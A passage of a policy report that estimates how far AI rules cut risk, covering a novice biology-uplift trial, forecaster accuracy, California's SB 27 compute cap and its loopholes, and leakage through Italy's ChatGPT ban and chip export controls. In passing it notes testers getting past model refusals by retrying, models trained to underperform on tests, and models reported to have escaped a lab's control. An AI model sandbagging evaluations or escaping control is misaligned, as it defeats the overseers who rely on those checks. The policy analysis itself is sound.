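The division is harder still because screening also works against attackers who don't use AI. Part of the 0.85-point reduction may have come from lowering the original 0.3% risk, in which case the package removed less than 89% of the risk AI added. The three percentages are also medians of separate answers, so the difference between two of them may not match the effect a typical expert expected.

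A conditional forecast may also overstate how much risk the capability itself causes. An expert asked to imagine a model beating top virologists by early 2026 may picture a world where AI is advancing faster in general, with better tools for attackers of every kind. Some of the rise to 1.5% could reflect that broader progress, in which case a restriction that removed only this capability would lower the risk by less than 1.2 percentage points.

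### The Active Site trial

A randomised trial can measure at least one link directly. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

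Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models beforehand. Participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure of success, which Active Site registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

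Four people in the language-model group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes among 153 people, the ratio of the first rate to the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged or more than doubled it. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

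The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raise success at a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate for mid-2025 models, but they chose the analysis after seeing the data, and the range includes no effect.

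Other evidence suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems and found that language models made them about four times as accurate. Novices with the models beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. In Active Site's laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used language models more did no better at the cell task. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when an answer was wrong or what to ask next. Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less confident that the models were useful, while people without them became more confident.

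The trial differs from a real attempt in ways that bias its results in both directions. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so their success rates overstate what novices could do on their own. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and some participants would have got further with more time. It also used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced systems, and that warning applies more strongly in December 2026 than it did in February. No repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published.

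### Were the forecasters any good?

The trial also allowed a rare test of expert elicitation, because the Forecasting Research Institute had collected predictions before anyone knew the outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | With language models |
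|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could be partly chance.

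The earlier panel had made the opposite mistake. Its median member did not expect a model to match the top virology team until after 2030. Williams, Righetti and colleagues had the comparison done and found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so in April 2025, within months of the survey. So one panel underestimated models' knowledge, and the other overestimated how much that knowledge would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. It makes more sense to treat forecasts of benchmark scores as probably too slow and forecasts of practical uplift as probably too high than to adjust every risk forecast in the same direction. However, two cases are thin support for either adjustment.

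A model passed the virology test earlier than expected, which also casts doubt on the 1.5%. Read literally, the experts' answers implied a 1.5% risk if a model passed by early 2026, and o3 passed well before then. Yet the 77 forecasters' own median estimate later in 2025 was 0.3%, the same as before, for a slightly broader definition of the disaster. The two panels differed, and some members of the second may not have known about the result. Still, the comparison suggests that people attach more danger to a capability when they imagine it than when it exists and no visible harm has followed. We can't tell from these estimates whether that change is a sensible correction or complacency.

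The forecasters responded modestly to evidence. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's outcome, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

Estimates can be checked against reality for laboratory results and benchmark scores, but hardly for epidemics, which are too rare. Some researchers hope that language models could stand in for scarce experts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed such simulated experts, and some were worried by the lack of evidence that they work. Comparing them with human panels would not settle whether they work, because human expert groups also disagree with one another.

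### From measured uplift to harm

Uplift in a laboratory is a change in one step of an attack, but estimating risk requires the change across all the steps. Righetti built a model to estimate the overall change from the change in one step. It covers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people and multiplies six quantities: how many people have the education and money, what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory, what share could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic (more than 10,000 deaths), and how many people an epidemic would kill.

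Righetti does the first four steps separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. The model's estimates without advanced AI assistance are about 89,000 people who could succeed and a 0.15% yearly risk of an epidemic.

The main scenario assumes that a future trial finds AI raising the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%, and that AI also helps them plan. The number of people who can make the virus rises elevenfold, to 981,000, and the yearly risk rises sevenfold, to 1.05%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to almost 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates of the yearly risk. Their median estimates were 0.1% without AI's help and 0.6% with it.

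The trial result in that scenario accounts for only part of the increase. Multiplying Righetti's central values gives a baseline risk of 0.16%, close to the published figure. Changing only the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% raises the risk to about 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that people with doctorates become twice as likely to succeed and people without degrees about ten times as likely, which raises the risk to 0.69%. The remaining increase, to about 1.1%, comes from assuming that twice as many people in the two less expert groups would try. That assumption accounts for nearly half the total increase, and no laboratory trial could test it. Righetti considers the evidence on willingness weak and thinks governments may have better private data.

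The same arithmetic gives a rough value of a from the Active Site result. If mid-2025 models raised laboratory success 1.42-fold for everyone without a doctorate and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%, and AI's help would account for about 10% of the risk. That share would be about 29% at the top of the trial's range (2.62-fold) and zero at the bottom. The table compares this result with the values that the other estimates imply. In each row, a is the increase in risk divided by the higher risk.

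| What AI is assumed to do | Risk without it | Risk with it | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise novices' laboratory success 1.42-fold, as estimated for mid-2025 models | 0.16% | 0.18% | 10% |
| Raise novices' success fivefold in a repeat of the trial | 0.3% | 0.7% | 57% |
| Enable half of non-experts to make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 76% |
| Match the top team on the virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 80% |
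| Help graduates in the laboratory and with planning, as in Righetti's scenario | 0.15% | 1.05% | 86% |

The rows define an epidemic differently, so their risk levels are not comparable, though the shares roughly are. The second row comes from Parry and colleagues, who asked forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. That fivefold uplift slightly more than doubled the median risk forecast. The result is almost the same with Righetti's central values, where risk doubles when novices become five times as successful. This agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent, because Righetti used the institute's 2025 survey to build the model and is also an author of both that survey and the Active Site trial.

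The large values of a are based on capabilities that analysts assumed, and the small one is based on the only uplift measured in a trial of this size. An evaluation of a restriction has to state which applies to the models it would restrict. A value near 10%, with a wide margin, is defensible for the models of mid-2025. The value is probably higher for current models, but how much higher is unknown. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected little change, predicting that 7% of the language-model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. It would be unwise to rely on those figures, because forecasts about a virology test had recently been five years late.

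The importance of each link can also change. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a survey of trends in AI and biology, remote-controlled and automated laboratories are reducing the need for years of hands-on training. If machines do the work that most of Active Site's participants failed to complete, knowledge becomes the scarcer input and restricting models removes more of the risk. Tighter screening of DNA orders would leave less risk for a model restriction to remove. Experts at a January 2026 workshop favoured layered defences across both AI and biology, and noted that hands-on skill and uncertain biological data make uplift hard to measure (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

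The risk depends on how quickly attackers could succeed, as well as on how likely they are to succeed eventually. Righetti estimates that, of would-be attackers who put in at least a month, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In the 2025 survey, about 85% of the expected successes by science graduates came from people who persisted for at least six months. An AI system therefore adds little risk if it makes a two-year project slightly easier, but it could add a great deal if it brings success within the first few months. This makes the faster progress of Active Site's language-model group more worrying than its final success rate, though we can't tell from eight weeks of data whether its lead would have lasted.

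The biggest gap in the evidence is about people who already have training. In Righetti's baseline, people with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. If AI doubled their laboratory success and did not help anyone else, the total risk would rise by about 74%, compared with 11% for the uplift that Active Site estimated among novices. Active Site's trial excluded trained people, and no comparable laboratory trial appears to have tested them. A value of *a* based only on novices could therefore be several times too low.

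## Whom the rule covers and how they can comply without becoming safer

Even when a restricted activity accounts for most of a risk, a rule reduces that risk only as far as people stop the activity. Coverage, the c in the formula, measures how much of it they stop. It depends on who falls under the rule's definitions, what they must change, who checks, and what their easiest lawful response is. The last factor matters because a company can comply fully and remain as dangerous as before. Public descriptions of a rule tend to focus on whom it covers, so c is easy to overestimate.

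California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a useful case because its terms are specific and its supporters have listed its weaknesses. Mowshowitz and Lifland and colleagues each published a detailed reading within two days of its introduction on 7 December 2026. Both readings endorse the bill, and Lifland and colleagues advised the Secure AI Project, one of its co-sponsors. Most of the objections across the two readings are reasons to make the bill stricter. An opponent would probably say more about cost and legality.

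### What SB 27 would require

The bill's two main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing power and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's existing law, SB 53, instead uses annual revenue above $500 million, according to Lawfare. A spending test covers a well-funded lab that sells nothing, which a revenue test would miss. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, expects it to reach the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

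The compute cap and the deployment lag would both start on 1 April 2027. The cap counts training, experiments and running AI agents as research. The lag restarts whenever a developer changes a model's weights (its trained parameters). During the lag, the developer may keep training the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and run it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes.

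The cap on AI R&D compute would slow research immediately, while the deployment lag would matter more once AI does most of the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as equal to lags or slightly better, and considers a combination ideal. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027, it could also slow AI progress in other ways, but the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal.

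The April date is doubtful. California bills usually take effect the following January, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) says a faster start needs a two-thirds vote or a special route such as the budget or emergency powers. The legislative session begins in earnest only on 4 January, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White). If the limits started in January 2028 instead, coverage during 2027 would be zero. Coverage could also fall to zero if a court suspended the law, and a US Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws (Moses, 2026).

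### The cheapest lawful responses

Lifland and colleagues worry most that companies will move their automated research to new models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which are exempt from the lag. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for such a model to outperform the older, larger ones that a lag of several months would allow. This depends on the difference in training compute. If the older model used ten times as much, algorithms would have to become ten times as efficient during the lag for the new model to catch up, so the objection is stronger for a long lag than for a short one. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, which could also weaken the cap.

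The exemption also affects the $1 billion test, because only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards it. A company that spends $1.3 billion on such research could shift $400 million to smaller models and escape both limits. A company that spends $10 billion would have to shift more than 90%, so the loophole is mainly useful to companies near the threshold.

A company can also comply by choosing how to count computing power. Suppose it has 100 identical chips, with 30 on research and 70 serving customers, and the cap on research is 30%. If the company counts what its chips could do at full speed, research takes 30% and nothing has to change. If it counts the operations the chips actually perform, and research jobs run at 40% of full speed while customer jobs run at 20%, research takes 46% and the company would have to cut it to about 18 chips. A company allowed to choose will use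 the first method. Developers with a wider mix of chips have more room to choose a favorable method.

Companies could also outsource their AI research. A start-up below the thresholds could use a large developer's newest model for AI research on the day of its release, and none of that work would count towards the large developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that the large developer would then obtain the results. An analyst can count this under coverage, since the covered company still benefits, and reserve "leakage" for work that benefits someone else, such as a rival abroad.

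A cap set as a percentage of computing power also lets research grow with the company. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about fractional caps. Suppose a company devotes 66% of its computing power to making models more capable and must cut this to 20%. Its research compute falls by 70%, but if its total computing power doubles every year, research compute returns to its old level in about 21 months. The cap would still keep research well below what the company would otherwise be doing by then, but it would not freeze progress. It also favors companies with many customers, because under a 20% cap a company can use one more chip for research for every four it adds to serve the public.

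A company barred from starting a large training run can, without using any loophole, keep improving its algorithms and apply all the improvements once the restriction ends. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this a software overhang and warns that it could produce a sudden burst of progress, or that others could steal the unused improvements. SB 27 partly avoids this problem because its cap covers experiments as well as training.

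The lag might encourage earlier releases, since a developer may sell a new model before using it for its own research. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project (the AI forecasting group to which Lifland and his co-authors belong), presents this as a benefit because society would see new capabilities before they accelerated research. That argument is reasonable for runaway automated research, the risk that the lag targets, but earlier sale is a drawback when the risk is biological or cyber misuse.

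### Who checks, and when

Lifland and colleagues note that SB 27's monthly reports need not be independently verified until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, although press accounts describe them as independently verified. Until then, the regulator has no auditing power of its own. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts even odds on a superhuman AI researcher by May 2027, and Lifland and the other co-authors have median dates later that year. If they are right, the most important period would end before anyone has to check the figures. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to worry about the delay.

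Until then, compliance would depend on penalties and on what employees are willing to report. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves the percentage blank. At $1 million a day, one continuing violation would cost $365 million a year. That is more than a third of the research budget of a company just above the threshold, but less than 2% of a $20 billion budget, so whether the fine would deter the largest developers depends on the missing percentage.

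Compliance is hard to verify even for rules that do not mention computing power. Lifland argues that to check a deployment lag, auditors must confirm that no internal job is running a restricted model, that work by publicly available models isn't re-entering the company, and that no hidden chips exist. In practice, auditors must account for all of the company's computing power.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could report how they use their computing power. Each company would log every job with the user, the type of chip, the hours used and the code or data involved. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as not advancing capabilities, and an outside auditor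 would check them. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not hold up against companies with a strong motive to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allows.

### Putting a number on coverage

An analyst can estimate c for a cap like SB 27's by multiplying four shares. The values here are invented except the third, which comes from a cut from 66% to 20% that Dean and Larsen use to illustrate their proposal.

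| Share | If the rule works as intended | If research moves to exempt models | If nobody verifies | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky research done by companies that meet the definition | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Part of that research that the rule's terms reach | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Part of it that companies must give up | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Part of the required change that really happens | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
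| Coverage (c) | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

This rule applies to companies responsible for 90% of the research, but it changes at most 30% of the research, and only 6% when both problems are present. With the other values from the report's opening example, a rule that gains no time for safety work must change more than about 31% of the research to reduce risk at all. All four versions fall short of that, although a rule that changes so little would probably also prevent less safety work than the example assumed.

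Even 0.30 may be too high for a compute cap. Researchers who lose 70% of their computing power will drop their least promising experiments first, so progress should slow by less than 70%. Supporters of pacing therefore usually estimate the delay directly. In the post announcing their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by self-improving AI) by a year. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to agree on something more durable.

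SB 27 would start later, has no percentage yet, and contains loopholes that a fully verified cap would not have. The one-year delay that Lifland and colleagues hope to gain from it therefore looks like an upper bound, and an evaluation of the bill as introduced should use a shorter one.

### Definitions that cover too much

Drafters can close most of these loopholes by widening the definitions, but the rule then also covers harmless or protective work. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define capability research precisely, so they deliberately count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. A company then gains little by relabelling research as safety work, but the cap also restricts real safety work that improves models.

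Over time, a fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times SB 27's threshold, would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary products by then. Better algorithms will also let developers build models below the threshold that can do what only much larger ones can do today. SB 27's spending test helps keep the rule from becoming too broad by sparing small companies with a single large model.

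Recursive self-improvement is even harder to define. Focal News describes it as AI systems building more capable successors. At one extreme, a system designs and trains its successor with no human involved. At the other, an engineer asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training code. In between, models generate training data, propose experiments or run them overnight. If a ban covers only the first extreme, a company can comply by having an employee approve each step. If it covers the second, it bans a normal part of programming, including programming for safety tests.

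The consequences of a poor definition depend on what it triggers. Under the proposed California moratorium on self-improving AI that KTVU reported, the definition determines whether work may continue at all. AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk that developers must assess and report, so an overly broad definition would mostly produce extra paperwork. SB 27 avoids some of the problem by limiting how much research companies do and which models they use for it. Someone must still decide when a model's output "materially" improves a training process, and Lifland and colleagues, who like the definition of the lag, think it may be too vague to enforce.

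The proposed federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the broadest coverage because its ban extends to systems with listed "precursor" traits. Including precursors is sensible because a ban that applies only once a superintelligence exists may come too late. But traits that appear early tend to be common, so the criticism in Reason magazine that AI already in use has the listed traits is serious even for someone who shares the sponsors' fears.

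Suppose that 200 AI systems are in use and 10 of them are real steps towards superintelligence. A list of traits catches 9 of the 10, along with 60 of the 190 harmless ones. The list covers 90% of the dangerous systems, but 87% of the systems the law bans are harmless, and some of those may be defensive tools. Banning harmless systems does not lower c, so a legislator who looked only at coverage would always prefer the longest list. But it raises S, the risk added by lost safety work, and adds costs that the formula leaves out.

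IFP, a think tank, proposes narrower measures for automated AI research, starting with transparency. Its criteria include slowing the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible and not systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. This approach makes sense while nobody can define the dangerous activity well, but transparency doesn't stop anything by itself, so its coverage depends on what regulators and companies do with the information.

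### What a rule can target

Many of these problems arise because danger is hard to measure, so rules regulate a substitute for it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that it is much easier to call for pacing than to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for it. The main mechanisms fail in different ways.

| Target | How closely it tracks danger | How easily outsiders can check it | Main way around it |
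|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a model | Loosely, and less so as algorithms improve | Fairly easily, from records of chip use | Train just below the threshold |
| Share of compute used for research | Tracks the speed of progress, not its safety | Only with a view of every job | Relabel research or enlarge the total |
| Age of the models used for research | Closely for runaway automation, hardly at all for misuse | Needs the same view, plus a judgement of what counts as research | Use small or outside models |
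| Capability scores | Fairly closely, if the tests measure the dangerous skill | Needs access to unreleased models | Train models to underperform on the tests |
| Assessed risk | Most closely, in principle | Hardest, since it rests on judgement | Put pressure on the assessors |
| Public release | Closely for misuse by customers, poorly for accidents inside a company | Most easily | Keep using the model internally |

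A rule that applies only at release is the easiest to check but leaves the largest gap. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which he attributes to experimental models that escaped the company's control during testing. Such a rule would not have covered those models.

The AI Futures Project's ideal rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum. This would give companies a reason to adopt safer but less efficient designs, which a compute cap does not. Most of the extra time from a percentage cap also comes while models are still relatively weak. The group thinks time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research.

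The group's illustrative limit is a 1% chance of an irreversible AI takeover per company per month. With three companies, the total risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. If the true monthly risk were 2%, it would reach 40% in just over eight months. Assessors would therefore have to distinguish 1% from 2%, but the middle half of the epidemic risk forecasts described earlier differed by a factor of 200. The AI Futures Project also concedes that companies would lobby the assessors and that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. Misuse of a compute rule is easier to expose, because whether a company exceeded its share is a factual question.

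The group puts risk limits last because they would take longer to prepare and be hard to run well. It suggests starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The next step would be either a limit on the age of the models used for AI research or minimum shares of computing power for other work, which regulators would adjust as they learned to measure capabilities. The group's example reserves at least 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. SB 27's quarterly review would allow similar adjustments, but until October 2028 the Office of Emergency Services would have to base them on figures that no outsider had been required to verify.

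## Displacement to other developers, users and countries

Work that a rule stops in one place may start again in another. The formula accounts for this with the leakage rate, L, and the relative danger of the displaced activity, m. If a rule prevents 100 risky training runs but causes 30 more abroad, L is 0.3.

L is hard to estimate because it should include only the activity that moves because of the restriction. Foreign developers would have carried out many training runs anyway, so counting those runs as displacement makes L too high. But L will be too low if an analyst counts only the companies that openly relocate, since customers and engineers can move without telling anyone. Estimating L therefore takes two forecasts, one for the place where the rule applies and one for everywhere else.

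### What moves and where it ends up

| What moves | Typical case | Usual speed | Danger at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, to the same model by another route | Someone reaches a blocked chatbot through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location | Hours or days | About the same, because the model and its safeguards are the same |
| Customers, to another firm | A business switches to a competitor's model | Days or weeks | Depends on the competitor's safeguards |
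| Development, to another country | A company trains its models abroad, or a foreign rival takes over its market | Months or years | Depends on testing, security and law there |
| Work, to another method | Developers turn to smaller models, better algorithms or open weights | Weeks to years | Anything from lower to much higher |

When a restriction pushes use to other models, the danger of those models matters as much as the amount of use that moves, as open-weight models show. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards in recent open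 models barely impeded its testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusal by trying a few more times. Open models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, although DeepSeek's got less far.

But the open models are less capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber operations when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

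An estimate of m has to account for both the weaker safeguards and the weaker capability of the model that users move to. Suppose a closed model would be fully useful to an attacker but its safeguards block 90% of harmful requests, while an open model is 60% as useful and blocks nothing. An attacker who moves from the closed model to the open one gets six times as much help (0.6 against 0.1), so m is 6. If one in five of the suppressed users moves (L = 0.2), L × m is 1.2, and the rule increases misuse. If the closed model's safeguards blocked only 30% of harmful requests, m would be about 0.86, and the same share of users moving would cancel 17% of the benefit.

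An m of 6 applies only to people who would have stayed with a familiar product if a rule on closed models had not taken it away. An attacker who knows that the open model is six times as helpful is probably using it already, so the rule does not displace that person.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The cleanest evidence about movement between users comes from Italy. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the block lasted from the next day until late April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to study programmers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, which publicly records much of what its users do and when.

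Comparing Italian programmers before and after the ban would mix its effect with everything else that changed that week, including the approach of Easter. Kreitmeir and Raschky used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a similar group the rule did not affect:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (comparison countries after − comparison countries before)

The estimate is right only if, without the ban, Italian activity would have changed by the same amount as activity in the comparison countries. Nobody can observe that, but a researcher can check whether activity in the two groups followed similar trends before the ban and whether the method gives a false effect for weeks when nothing happened.

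The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. The main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of a release over the first two working days fell by 1.0 percentage point in Italy and rose by 0.2 points in the comparison countries. The estimated effect is therefore −1.2 points, a drop of about 50% relative to the average chance of 2.4%. Over the next three working days, the estimated effect was close to zero.

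The 50% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It applies only to releases, which are rare, by users with an affiliation. Broader measures of the same users' output showed no significant change. The main results contain sixteen estimates of the ban's effect, across different groups, periods and measures, and only this one is significant at the 5% level. About one of the sixteen would be expected to reach that level by chance even if the ban had no effect.

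*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that version. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. It found no significant effect on overall output, and the margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 4%, far less than 50%. Italian users did become about a third less likely to close an issue (resolve a reported bug or request). Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, but this effect then faded. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's errors may have wasted more of beginners' time than its help saved, or that it was a distraction.

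The results on circumvention are more consistent across the two versions. The 2023 version compares Italy with a combination of other EU countries weighted to match Italy's earlier pattern. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points higher than expected on Google's relative scale, and averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymity network, was roughly 9% higher, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. The 2024 version also reports a sudden jump in circumvention.

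These figures show that people looked for a way round the ban within days, but they don't give a value for L. Google's scale measures interest relative to other searches, not the number of people, and the paper has no daily data on actual VPN use. Users could also switch without a VPN, because GitHub's own coding assistant, Copilot, and the chatbots Claude and Bard remained available. Output didn't fall, which could mean that substitution was easy or that ChatGPT was not yet very useful for programming.

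Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that Italian firms with high exposure to generative AI underperformed similar European stocks by about 9% during Italy's ChatGPT ban, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of their work by the asset manager Mirova. But share prices reflect expectations, and investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules.

The Italian case shows that a limit on access based on users' location will leak quickly when the service keeps running in neighbouring countries. The ban did not touch OpenAI's chips, staff or training runs, so it can't show how a developer would respond to losing them. A developer can't move a data centre over a weekend, which suggests that L would be lower at first. But L could rise later, because a developer has far more at stake than a programmer who has lost a chatbot, and has years to adapt. A four-week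 ban is too short to show such a rise.

The ban could have succeeded despite leakage. An Italian who used ChatGPT through a VPN exposed as much personal data as before, so m was about 1 for the harm the authority cared about. But the authority lifted the ban after OpenAI responded to its privacy concerns. Any benefit came from changing the company's conduct, which a study of programmers could not measure.

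### US chip export controls

The controls on chip exports to China have lasted long enough for slower responses to appear. In October 2022, the United States banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. It added more controls in 2023 and 2024, and the United States and its allies also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200.

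Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China’s AI*, proposes three measures for judging such controls: China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its AI models, and its share of the AI infrastructure market. Judging the controls by each measure leads to very different conclusions.

China is far behind in chipmaking. Just after the H200 decision, McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer, and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's own plans showed its new chips for 2026 performing worse than its best chip of 2025. Nor was Huawei making enough chips to compensate. Even assuming output well above public estimates, McGuire expected the company to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These forecasts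 are a year old and McGuire supports the controls, but most of the assumptions favour Huawei.

China's stock of computing power is larger than its production suggests. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance in a worldwide dataset and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one, though the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total. Parrack's more recent ratio of nine to one uses a different measure, so the two ratios don't establish a trend. The gap between companies can be wider. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

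Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips despite the controls, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. McGuire thinks most of Huawei's recent AI chips may contain these dies. The rules also leave a large legal gap, because they let Chinese companies rent American chips through cloud services. As Pilz and colleagues point out, a supercomputer's location is therefore weak evidence of who uses it.

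These figures allow a rough estimate of L for chips. Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue. Suppose that without them China would now be buying 20% of the computing power Nvidia makes. If Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, its chips replace a fifth of what China lost, so L is 0.2. This overstates Huawei's contribution, since it would have made some AI chips anyway. Smuggled chips, rented chips and other Chinese manufacturers raise L, but no reliable total for them is available. If together they added as much as Huawei, L would be 0.4, and the controls would still have kept most of the lost computing power out of China.

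A comparison of model quality is much less reassuring. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, did even better on one widely used index. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), it scored 55 at release, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

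So L for chips can be very different from L for capability. The controls limit computing power, but most of the harms that worry people depend on what models can do, and capability also spreads through published research, open weights and imitation. An evaluation that counts only chips will make the controls look more effective than they are.

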